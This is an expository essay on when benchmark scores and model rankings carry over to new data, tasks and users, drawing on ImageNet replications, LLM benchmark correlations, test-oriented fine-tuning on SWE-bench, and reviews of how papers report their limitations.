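When a subfield has 20 of the 300 physics claims, its own score is the better one to use only if the gap $\delta$ exceeds about 8.6 points. Below that, a physicist in the subfield would do better to use the 80% for all of physics. But nobody knows $\delta$ in advance, and 20 claims are too few to estimate it well.

A compromise, which statisticians call partial pooling, is to move each subfield's score part of the way towards the topic's score. The weight on the subfield's own score is

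$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2/n},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies of the subfields. If $\tau$ is 5 points, $w$ is about 0.24, and a subfield where A scored 60% gets an estimate of about 75%. Mixed models like the ones NIST used make this adjustment automatically. It reduces the error on average, but it raises a low score that is accurate along with the ones that are merely unlucky. For a topic that really is unlike its neighbours, as social science is for Model A, that is the wrong correction.

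Test builders can avoid much of the problem by fixing the topics first and then writing enough items for each. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) draws its science topics from the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow. A language model wrote the questions, and three others checked them. The benchmark has 2,228 questions in 24 areas, with 84 to 99 in each. Because the areas are nearly equal in size, averaging over questions gives almost the same result as averaging over areas. Using a published standard also lets outsiders check which topics are missing, but it doesn't guarantee that the questions fit their labels. A former science teacher who reviewed the questions found that they did not align perfectly with the standards.

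Even with about 90 questions per area, a model that scores 80% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points in each area. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 250 questions per area. Covering 15 subfields of physics would then take nearly 3,700 claims, so a publisher that works in only two of them would do better to collect 500 claims from those two.

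## When rankings carry over although scores do not

Collecting 500 new claims is a lot of work for a publisher that only wants to know which of two models to buy. The publisher may not care whether the better model gets 83% or 73% of the publisher's claims right, as long as the model that leads on the benchmark also leads on those claims. It then needs only ranking transfer, which means that the models keep the same order in another setting even if their scores change. Score transfer means that the accuracy measured on the evaluation set also holds in the other setting, within a stated margin.

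In *Elements of External Validity* (2023), the political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman draw a similar distinction for experiments. Effect-generalization carries the size of an effect over to another setting, while sign-generalization carries over only its direction, which is often all that a decision depends on. Switching from model B to model A is like a treatment whose effect is the difference between their accuracies. The ranking transfers if that difference keeps its sign, even if both accuracies fall a long way.

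### Ability, difficulty and interaction

A simple model shows when the sign holds. Write the accuracy of model $m$ on stratum $k$ as

$$a_{mk} = \theta_m - b_k + \gamma_{mk}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability and $b_k$ is the difficulty of the stratum, which is the same for every model. The interaction $\gamma_{mk}$ is the number of points by which the model does better or worse on that stratum than its ability and the difficulty would predict. The gap between two models is then

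$$a_{Ak} - a_{Bk} = (\theta_A - \theta_B) + (\gamma_{Ak} - \gamma_{Bk}).$$

Difficulty cancels out, as anything that affects both models equally does. A stays ahead if

$$\theta_A - \theta_B > \gamma_{Bk} - \gamma_{Ak},$$

which means that its advantage in ability has to exceed the difference in interactions. For a mix of strata, the right-hand side becomes the average of those differences, weighted by each stratum's share.

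If we take each invented model's benchmark score as its ability, 83 for A and 79.5 for B, the accuracies by topic split as follows, in percentage points.

| Topic | Difficulty compared with the whole benchmark | A's interaction | B's interaction | A's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedicine | −3.75 (easier) | +3.25 | −3.25 | 3.5 + 6.5 = 10 |
| Physics | +1.25 | −1.75 | +1.75 | 3.5 − 3.5 = 0 |
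| Social science | +18.75 (harder) | −14.25 | +14.25 | 3.5 − 28.5 = −25 |

B overtakes A at the publisher with 60% social science because the interaction on that topic favors B by 28.5 points, while A's ability is only 3.5 points higher. Social science is hard for both models, but that alone would not have put B ahead.

A third invented model, C, gets 96% of biomedical, 93% of physics and 80% of social-science claims right, which gives it a benchmark score of 93.5%. On these topics it leads B by 16, 13 and 5 points and A by 6, 13 and 30. C therefore ranks first for any mix of the three topics, although its score could be anything from 80% to 96% depending on the mix.

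Ability in this model is an average over a chosen mix of topics, so it doesn't show whether A or B is better in general. If the three topics had equal weight, B would lead A by 5 points, 78.3 to 73.3.

Percentage points also distort the picture near the top and bottom of the scale. Psychometricians therefore usually put ability and difficulty inside an S-shaped curve. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, use such a model to forecast how language models improve with more computing power. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer to question $j$ is

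$$p_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m - z_j)}},$$

where $z_j$ is the question's difficulty. Suppose one model's ability exceeds another's by 1 on this scale. On a question that the weaker model gets right half the time, the stronger one succeeds 73% of the time. On an easy question, where the weaker one succeeds 95% of the time, the stronger one reaches 98%. The lead shrinks from 23 points to 3 without any interaction, so a lead that changes size is weak evidence that models differ in their strengths. A lead that changes sign is much better evidence, because in this model the abler system has the higher chance on every question and so the higher expected score on any set of them.

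Truong and colleagues estimate models' abilities on one benchmark and use them to predict accuracy on another, after training on results from 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions. They limit the method to benchmarks that are meant to measure the same thing, which amounts to assuming that one model's advantage over another changes little between benchmarks.

With many models, the same comparison becomes one of variances. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, study rankings of AI agents with a method from educational measurement called generalizability theory. Leaving out their terms for individual tasks and for the software around the model, the reliability of a ranking based on $n_b$ benchmarks is

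$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{BM}^2/n_b},$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance of ability among the models and $\sigma_{BM}^2$ the variance of the interactions between models and benchmarks. A value near 1 means that the order mostly reflects ability, and a value near 0 that it mostly reflects which benchmarks somebody chose. Adding a few obsolete models to the comparison raises $\sigma_M^2$ and with it the reliability, but it makes the order of the two leaders no more certain.

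### Image recognition

The best evidence that rankings transfer comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected Flickr photos uploaded at about the same time as the originals and had crowd workers check the labels under the original instructions. When they ran existing models on 10,000 of the new images, every model scored 11 to 14 points lower, but almost all kept their rank.

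| Model | Original accuracy | Original rank | New accuracy | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNASNet-large | 82.9% | 1 | 72.2% | 3 |
| NASNet-large | 82.5% | 4 | 72.2% | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 21 | 67.0% | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 43 | 61.9% | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 64 | 44.0% | 64 |

The new accuracies lie close to a straight line, 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. Because the line rises, it preserves the order of the models. A one-point lead on the old images became a lead of 1.11 points on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, a smaller test that Recht and colleagues rebuilt in the same way, a one-point lead became 1.69 points.

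Recht and colleagues considered whether the drop came from chance, from years of tuning models to the original test images, or from the new images being harder. Chance is too small to explain it, because the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost more than early ones, because they had been through more rounds of it, but they lost slightly less. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly, so nearly the whole change was in $b_k$.

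Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested whether the pattern extends beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to the neural networks of the day, and plotted each one's accuracy on unfamiliar data against its accuracy on familiar data. Once they stretched the scale near 0% and 100%, the points fell close to a straight line for many kinds of change in the data. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet, 99.1% on images that share CIFAR-10's labels but come from another collection, and 98.4% on satellite images from later years, scored on the worst-performing region. This regularity is an empirical finding that domain adaptation theory doesn't predict, since the theory's bounds allow accuracies to scatter widely in such cases.

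Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) changed the data much more drastically in *ImageNot*. They collected 1,000 images for each of 1,000 classes, matching ImageNet in size but using only classes that ImageNet lacks. A program matched web images to classes by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. They then trained six well-known architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), on the new collection. The best reached about 50% accuracy, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, but the architectures ranked in the same order on both. To avoid steering the results towards the order they already knew, they fixed the range of training settings in advance and gave every architecture the same number of attempts.

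Noisy labels can change models' scores without changing their order. If a tenth of a test's labels are random, a model that would have scored 80% scores about 72%, and one that would have scored 70% scores about 63%. Salaudeen and Hardt use this kind of example to argue that a benchmark should be judged by whether its rankings are robust. In his book on benchmarks, Hardt concludes more broadly that their main contribution to science has been rankings of models, not measurements of how good each model is.

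The experiment ranks architectures trained from scratch on the same new images, whereas a buyer usually compares finished models trained on different mixes of data. The six architectures also span ten years of rapid progress, which makes them easy to rank. In the smaller CIFAR-10 comparison, the two best were too close to separate.

### One factor behind many tests

Language models show a similar but weaker pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

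Several groups have looked for a single factor behind such agreement. They usually use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90% of the variance across five benchmarks and 19 models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses a related method and attributes 75% to one factor across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half for a much larger and more varied set of tests. In *CogBattery* (2026), which uses a battery of psychological tasks, the first component explains only 39% of the variance among 54 models, and a model's score on it rises with the model's number of parameters.

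These shares aren't directly comparable, because the smallest possible first component depends on the number of benchmarks. It is 20% of the variance with five benchmarks but less than 3% with 39. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* explains, principal component analysis also treats all variation as shared, including effects of one benchmark's wording or answer format. Still, a shared factor that accounts for at least half the variance is much larger than chance would produce, and it explains why any good benchmark can distinguish strong language models from weak ones.

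Model rankings can agree strongly within a field but weakly between fields. In *DEPART*, model identity accounts for 67% of the variance on multilingual tests of language understanding, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others. *DEPART* found no such carry-over among the reasoning tests, which covered mathematics, common sense and working out what a pronoun refers to.

How far a ranking extends depends on why the shared factor exists. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. Models may have one underlying ability, so that a developer who raises it improves everything at once. Or they may have many unrelated abilities, which developers train separately because customers want all of them. Past benchmark scores look much the same either way, but only an underlying ability would extend the ranking to a task that no developer had prepared for. Epoch's second component is some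 evidence for separate training. Its value is high for models that are good at operating computers and comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest values all belong to Anthropic's Claude models of 2024 and 2025. This is consistent with Anthropic having concentrated on agentic coding, but the evidence is weak because the component is barely larger than random data would give.

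The image experiments compared models that varied widely in quality, were trained on the same data but not directly on the test, and mostly did the same task on new pictures. Most comparisons of language models lack these advantages. Some studies change one of these conditions and keep the others mostly the same, and the ranking of models then becomes much less stable.

### Close competitors

A line that fits hundreds of models well can still be a poor guide to which of two models with similar scores will do better. Suppose the accuracies of a group of models have a standard deviation of 15 points in the new setting, and a line through the old scores accounts for 98% of the variation. The models then scatter around the line by about 2 points. Two models with predicted scores ten points apart will almost never swap places, but two with predicted scores one point apart will swap more than a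 third of the time. For example, the models ranked first and fourth in Recht and colleagues' table were 0.4 points apart on the old images and tied to one decimal place on the new ones.

Epoch AI warns that its correlations also depend on the range of models compared. Some benchmarks have scores for models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order.

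In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 architectures with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% and trained them further on six image datasets collected for practical purposes. Over the whole range, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on the practical tasks, but most of this trend disappeared among models above 70%.

| Task | Points gained per extra ImageNet point, models above 70% | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
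| --- | --- | --- |
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in wildlife-camera photos | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma in photos of skin | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Eye damage from diabetes | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

The trend could vanish because a task is so easy that every decent model scores near the maximum. That probably applies to the satellite images, on which the models scored between 98% and 99.4%. It doesn't apply to the eye scans, where stronger variation of the training images alone raised the score by 0.03 on a scale up to 1. The trend in the table predicts a gain of only about 0.001 across the whole range of ImageNet accuracy above 70%. A hospital that wanted a better detector would have gained more from improving its training data than from choosing a model by its ImageNet ranking.

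### Unequal preparation

Two language models are rarely equally prepared for a test. One may have trained on thousands of texts that resemble the test questions, and the other on very few. In the ability model, this difference is an interaction. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how much it matters by removing most of it. They gave 61 open models the same additional training on the practice data for each of 24 benchmarks, then tested the resulting 1,464 models.

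Without the extra training, Kendall's tau between two benchmarks averaged 0.52, so about 76% of pairs of models were in the same order on both. With the training, tau averaged 0.76 and 88% of pairs were in the same order. Preparing the models equally therefore removed about half of the disagreements. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose most for NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average tau with the other benchmarks went from 0.23 to 0.74.

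Without equal training, a benchmark's subject was a poor guide to which rankings would agree. The rankings from two mathematics benchmarks had a tau of 0.55, and those from two language-understanding benchmarks averaged 0.54, hardly more than the overall 0.52. After equal training, a single component accounted for 86% of the variance in scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components other researchers have found may mostly reflect how much practice each model had.

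Some of the agreement probably comes from the choice of models and tests. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and the smallest and largest keep their order on nearly any test. The selection also left out six benchmarks where training gave odd results, such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve. Rankings might have been least stable on those six.

The method ranks models by their potential after adaptation. That is the right ranking for a company that will fine-tune an open model on its own cases. A company that uses a model without adapting it will also be affected by the models' unequal preparation, so for that company the disagreements among ordinary rankings reflect real differences between the products. If Model A is poor at social science because its training data included little of it, the publisher will get that weakness along with the model.

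### Tuning towards the test

A model's rank on a benchmark is least likely to carry over when the model has had extra training on that benchmark's kind of task. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models that other groups had trained on records of agents fixing reported bugs, the kind of task in SWE-bench. They used recent problems from LiveCodeBench and new tasks from Django, the project that supplies nearly half of SWE-bench Verified. The Django tasks were to write a missing method from its description, complete a half-written method, and find and repair a broken one. The table gives the change in points after the extra training.

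| Tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Write | Complete | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |
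| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |

The tuned models gained 13 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified but did worse in 18 of the 28 other comparisons. Four of them started from the same 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which scores 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified, far below all four, but is better than all of them at completing and repairing code.

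Many of the small changes could be chance, since each score on the Django tasks comes from one attempt at each of 359 problems and has a margin of error of about 5 points. Two of the models, including the one with the largest losses, sometimes ignored the format instructions, which accounts for some of the worst results. The gains on writing methods are fairly consistent, with six of the seven models improving. But the table shows no general gain close to 20 or 30 points. Much of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified may come from practice at working as an agent, which the Django tasks didn't require.

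The same happened when Shibaev and colleagues did the training themselves. They trained two models separately on each of the three Django tasks, which gave six models. All six improved by 5 to 23 points on the task they were trained on, but they got worse in 13 of 18 comparisons on tasks they were not trained on.

ImageNet researchers also tuned their models to one test for years, and the models' rankings still carried over. They mostly used test scores to choose among designs and settings, and a single accuracy figure reveals little about the test, whereas the seven coding models learned directly from thousands of worked examples of the tested task. When a leaderboard mixes models with and without such practice, its ranking includes a large interaction between model and test, and users can't tell from the scores which models had the practice.

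Contestants who can see their own scores while they work may tune towards them too. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest for industrial-maintenance agents with 149 teams, a public leaderboard and a hidden final test. In the planning part, the rank correlation between public and hidden scores was 0.69 among 20 teams, and the hidden scores were 11.3 points lower on average. In the part where agents carried out tasks, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams, but with so few teams the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. The 20 planning teams also had only eight different public scores, so many were tied and the public order was partly arbitrary.

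### New items, new circumstances, new tasks

Whether a ranking carries over also depends on what changes between the test and the use. Miller and colleagues found that models' scores on the original and new images fell close to a line when the new images came from a rebuilt test, another collection, later years or foggy weather. They found no such line when they added random noise to images, or when tumour detectors trained on tissue slides from some hospitals were tested on slides from another hospital with different staining and scanning. For animals photographed by wildlife cameras in new places, the line accounted for 88% of the variation in scores among models pretrained on ImageNet, and 54% among models that were not. The two groups also followed different lines, so a model could score higher than one from the other group on familiar cameras and lower on new ones.

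The source of the images may explain part of the result on practical tasks as well. Fang and colleagues found that the 12 datasets on which earlier researchers had seen consistent gains from better ImageNet models all came from the web, often through searches on Flickr or Google. ImageNet came from Flickr too. Four of the six practical tasks, whose images came from sources such as clinics, fields and satellites, showed little or no gain. But better models did help on the wildlife-camera photos, which don't come from the web either.

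In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) compared the effects of changing the items and changing the task. They tested 23 open models on four well-known common-sense benchmarks, a reworked version of each, and eight other tasks that draw on common sense, such as working out what somebody falsely believes or whether a sequence of events is physically possible. Three of the four reworked versions ranked the models in roughly the original order. The fourth, a paraphrased set of questions about ambiguous pronouns, ranked them differently.

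On the eight other tasks, models moved by six places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 23 models would differ by about 7.7 places on average, so for many of these tasks the benchmarks predicted rankings only slightly better than a random list would. They did predict results on the tasks about false beliefs and physical plausibility. On questions about implied meaning, models with better benchmark scores tended to do worse by one of the two measures.

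Sampling error must account for some of this, since the eight tasks have between 31 and about 200 questions each. A score from 60 questions has a margin of error of about 12 points, enough to change the order of many models. The benchmarks' labels didn't help with prediction either, as a test of social common sense predicted social tasks no better than other tests did. Once Gevers and Daelemans controlled for a model's size, family and scores on three unrelated tests, no benchmark had a statistically significant link with any of the eight tasks, although 23 models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

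In tests of AI agents, unlike question-answering tests, the scaffold can change as well as the model. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, tracks its progress and carries out its commands. According to Patel and colleagues, a team led by Bandel found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks. Patel and colleagues compare this with the ImageNet result, which they describe as a case of ranks falling after a modest change in the data. But on ImageNet the scores fell and the ranks hardly moved, so rankings seem less stable for agents than for image classifiers.

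Hardy and colleagues measured how scaffolds affect the reliability of rankings, using about 30,000 runs of 54 models and 13 scaffolds on nine agent benchmarks. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 on every benchmark when they ranked complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.84 when they ranked the models themselves, because a model that leads in one scaffold may trail in another. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the reliability for models was 0.148, and adding unlimited similar tasks would raise it only to 0.153.

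Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the estimated reliability of a model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because advantages specific to one benchmark average out. The pooled estimates also matched the rankings on four left-out agent benchmarks better than a plain average of the nine scores did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 compared with 0.46. They did better on all four, though each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models.

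A broad average suits a user whose tasks are varied. For a narrow use it can hide the interaction that matters, as the average over three topics hid Model A's weakness in social science. A user with a narrow task can learn more from how a model's lead varies across strata than from its average lead. One test that Patel and colleagues propose is to hold out one kind of equipment at a time and check whether the agents keep the same order on it. In the same test on the invented benchmark, A would rank above B on biomedicine and physics together but below B on social science, and C would rank first every time.

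### Which decisions need a score

Some decisions depend only on how models rank. A publisher that will certainly use one of two equally expensive models needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, and a researcher testing a new training method needs to know whether it beats the old one. Kendall's tau is a crude guide for these decisions because it counts every swapped pair equally, however far apart the two models score. If two models read eye scans equally well, choosing either does no harm, but a publisher that picks A over B gets a model that scores 13 points lower.

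The gaps between models can change a good deal even when their order holds. On ImageNot, a lead was on average less than half as large as on ImageNet, which would turn a 13-point lead into one of about 6. That difference matters if the models differ in price. Suppose model B is more accurate than model A but costs 40 cents more per claim, and correcting a wrong verdict costs 5 dollars. A 13-point lead saves 65 cents per claim in corrections, so B is worth its price. A 6-point lead saves only 30 cents, so A is the better buy.

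The score itself, not just the ranking, matters when deciding whether to use a model at all, how many editors should check its work, and whether it has crossed a safety threshold. PNASNet-large stayed among the top three on the rebuilt ImageNet, but its error rate rose from 17.1% to 27.8%, so anyone who had planned to correct its mistakes by hand would have had over 60% more to correct than expected. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were less reliable than rankings on every agent benchmark they examined, and they single out capability thresholds as a use that depends on the actual score.

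When the models differ widely in accuracy, the publisher can answer all of these questions by labelling a small sample of its own claims. About 190 claims would give an 80% chance of confirming a true lead of 13 points, assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated. The same claims would measure B's accuracy to within 6 points. Confirming A's 3.5-point lead on the benchmark's own mix would take nearly 2,000 claims.

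## What published results say about their limits, and what they could say

A publisher that can't label 190 claims of its own has to rely on published results. To reweight Model A's score, it needs the accuracy on each topic and the number of claims behind each figure. It also needs the dates and journals of the papers in the test to tell how its own claims differ from the test claims. Two large reviews indicate how often research papers report this information.

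### How benchmark papers choose their items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and divided the remaining papers among 29 expert reviewers. Among other things, the reviewers recorded how the compilers had chosen their items.

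| Way of choosing items | Used at least in part | Only method used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted: define a range of tasks and pick items from it deliberately | 55.2% | 17.5% |
| By criterion: select items from a larger set by stated rules | 46.2% | 10.8% |
| By convenience: take data that are easy to get | 27% to 39% | 12.3% |
| At random: define a range of tasks and draw from it by chance | 17.1% | 7.0% |

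(The paper gives 27.0% in one place as the total for convenience sampling and in another as an addition to the 12.3% that used nothing else.)

A benchmark built by convenience sampling inherits the constraints that shaped its source. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME questions wouldn't predict how accurately it calculates with larger numbers. Random sampling avoids this problem only if the sample comes from the right collection. One benchmark in the "random" group sampled informal text from Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, so its scores describe text of that kind.

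Only 16.0% of the papers, about 71, used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the others, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is more than chance.

About half of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed (53.4%) offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what its authors intended. This standard was fairly low, since authors only had to suggest that their design captured users' intentions better. Fewer papers (31.2%) compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, which is the closest the review comes to evidence that scores transfer. The review gives no separate figure for papers that justify their items as representative.

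The percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers on a sample of 46 papers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, whereas most people learn about a benchmark from a later paper or a company's announcement. Even if a test set's compiler describes its limits in detail, a model developer can still quote the score without mentioning them.

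### What authors concede about their own work

Since late 2022, ACL and EMNLP, two large conferences on language processing, have required every accepted paper to include a section on its limitations. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) collected 16,067 such sections from 2020 to 2025 for *What Limits Us?* and used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to label the statements in them.

| What the authors mention | Share of papers |
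| --- | --- |
| Deliberate limits on what they studied | 62.9% |
| Results that may not carry over to other domains, languages or datasets | 15.0% |
| Skewed data or missing groups | 10.1% |
| Assumptions or data unlike real use | 7.1% |
| Models or datasets that go out of date | 2.3% |
| Test data that may have been in the training data | 1.8% |

The large share in the top row mostly concerns matters other than dates, sources and topics. In 2025, 17.5% of papers reported testing only certain models or model sizes, and 13.2% reported covering only certain languages. Another 11.3% mentioned relying on one dataset or a narrow selection, and 8.1% mentioned confining the work to a specialised domain, up from 4.7% in 2023. Warnings about ageing appeared almost three times as often as expected in computational social science.

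A paper that proposes a faster way to train models may have no reason to warn that its data will age, and some authors give the warning elsewhere in the paper, so the 2.3% doesn't imply that the other 97.7% hid something. Measuring underreporting would require knowing how many papers needed the warning. The labels also contain errors. On 150 papers that people had also labelled, the language model reached an F1 of 0.80, but the researchers added the categories for real use and ageing after drawing up the list for that check, so they give no separate error rate for either.

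Neither review compares a paper's headline claim with its evidence, so neither would reveal an unsupported 83%. Some smaller audits do make this comparison. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) collected 17 published claims that a compressed model, a smaller or cheaper version of an existing one, is about as good as the original. Seven came from research papers, seven from model cards or blogs and three from vendors' documents. The audit checks whether each evaluation was large enough to detect the difference dismissed as negligible. A claim can fail this test and still be true, and several of the 17 are very probably correct, according to the audit. Checking claims this way is slow and error-prone. A later reading of the full sources found that one of the 17 quotations did not appear in its source, because somebody had put it together from a table cell.

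### Why reports leave the limits out

Leaderboards are part of the explanation. A leaderboard ranks models by a single number, and a score for each topic would leave Models A and B without a clear winner until somebody chose how to weight the topics. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* for releasing results on individual items, complain that leaderboards aggregate their results and release them inconsistently, so other researchers can't easily compare them or build on them. A paper, though, has room for a table of scores by topic.

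Page limits don't explain why limitations sections at ACL and EMNLP are so short, because neither conference counts them towards a paper's length. The median section in 2025 had 139 words and the average one covered about three kinds of limitation, which leaves fewer than 50 words for each. Length limits may explain why abstracts omit the composition of a test set.

Sometimes the dates and sources of a benchmark's items can no longer be recovered. Bean and colleagues found that 42.6% of benchmarks reused items from earlier benchmarks and 31.2% included items written by language models. If the original compilers didn't record a question's date and source, people who reuse it can't report them, and each reuse makes the origin harder to trace. The date when a model wrote a question is little help in dating its content, which comes from training text of many periods. A compiler can record a claim's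 date and journal in seconds when collecting it, but may be unable to recover them five years later.

Papers can also omit the model version. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits academic evaluations of AI in applied fields and proposes a reporting standard, VERSIO-AI, for stating which model version the researchers tested and how they obtained its answers. Without the version, a reader doesn't know the training cutoff, so can't tell whether the test items came before or after it.

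Claims also broaden as people repeat them, and this can begin in the original paper. The paper that introduced GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, presents them as useful for probing informal reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics but ask for more clarity where the interpretation extends to logical reasoning. Companies then broaden the labels further, as xAI did with the programming problems of LiveCodeBench. These individual cases show that claims do broaden, but not how often this happens between a paper and a press release.

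Among papers whose authors all worked at large companies, 56.6% stated a limit on what they had studied, compared with 63.6% of papers with no authors from large companies. This may not mean that companies are less forthcoming, because their researchers can afford to test more and larger models and so may have fewer such limits to state.

Reviewers' expectations can also discourage candour. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to fill in a checklist, which *AuditRepairBench* (2026) reproduces with its answers. One question is whether the main claims match the results and reflect how far they should generalize. According to the checklist, reviewers won't look kindly on a "no", so authors have a strong reason to answer "yes". *AuditRepairBench*, a collection of records for studying how rankings of AI agents change with the evaluator, gives a more informative answer. It states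 that the collection is not a general-purpose benchmark and lists where in the paper the limits appear.

### The objection that lists of limits are boilerplate

One argument against requiring a limitations section is that authors can't foresee every use of a benchmark. A claim-checking test might be used in a publisher's office, a ministry or a classroom, and a warning that covers all of these will be too vague to help in any of them. Authors would then fill the required section with stock phrases.

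Thaeprasit and colleagues found some support for this. Authors often followed a limitation with something more reassuring. When the next statement was not another limitation, it concerned future work 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.8% if the statements had been in random order. In 2025, 90 papers had a section that named no limitation. A typical one might list testing beyond two settings as future work without saying that the study had tested only those two.

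Limitations sections also look alike across the field. Of 1,160 combinations of research area and type of limitation, only 32 differed significantly from the average. This uniformity is partly due to small samples. An area had about 230 papers on average, so only about five would be expected to mention a problem as rare as ageing, too few to detect a moderate difference between areas.

The objection applies to warnings but not to descriptions. The warning "Our results may not generalize to other domains" is true of nearly every paper, so it helps nobody. A description such as "All 100 social-science claims come from one journal, and Model A got 50 of them right" is specific to one test and one model. The compilers only have to know what they collected to write it, and the publisher, who knows its own claims, can then compare them with the ones in the test.

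A description can still miss a feature that matters. Nobody can list every property of a thousand claims, and the compilers may not realise that the model handles interview studies worse than experiments. Naming the sources sometimes helps even then. A reader who sees "AIME" in the list and knows that the exam bans calculators can infer the problem with large numbers, even if the compilers never thought of it.

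### Standard forms for describing data and claims

Two proposals from 2018 set out what to document about a dataset. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement records why the compilers chose the texts, which variety of a language they contain, who wrote and annotated them, and when and where they were written. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which apply to datasets of any kind. They cover how the compilers collected and processed the data, what uses they advise against, and who will maintain the dataset.

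A third form describes a claim instead of a dataset. In 2017 the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a statement of the "constraints on generality" of its findings. Authors would specify the people, materials, procedures and period to which they expect the result to apply, and add that they have no reason to think it depends on anything else. If later researchers test the result and it fails within that range, the failure counts against the original claim, while a failure outside the range only confirms where the limits lie.

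A benchmark score needs two kinds of statement, usually from different people. The benchmark's compilers can describe, once for everyone, what the test set contains, and whoever reports a model's score has to say what they infer from the score.

Neither Bean and colleagues nor Thaeprasit and colleagues report how many papers use any of these forms. The best evidence on whether authors would adopt them comes from limitations sections. Fewer than 10% of ACL and EMNLP papers had one while it was optional, 97.8% did at the first conference that required it, and all did at EMNLP 2025. A rule can therefore make authors include a section, but the sections are short, which suggests that the rule doesn't make them say much. A form with specific fields might do better, because an empty field for the dates of the items is easier to notice than a missing sentence.

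Standard fields for documenting datasets and models are still at an early stage. NIST, the US standards institute, took comments on a first draft of its templates until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*.

### Publishing the result for each item

A table of scores by topic limits users to the groups it reports. With a file that lists the model's mark on every item and the item's date, source and topic, users can choose their own groups, reweight the score and calculate a confidence interval with the journal as the sampling unit.

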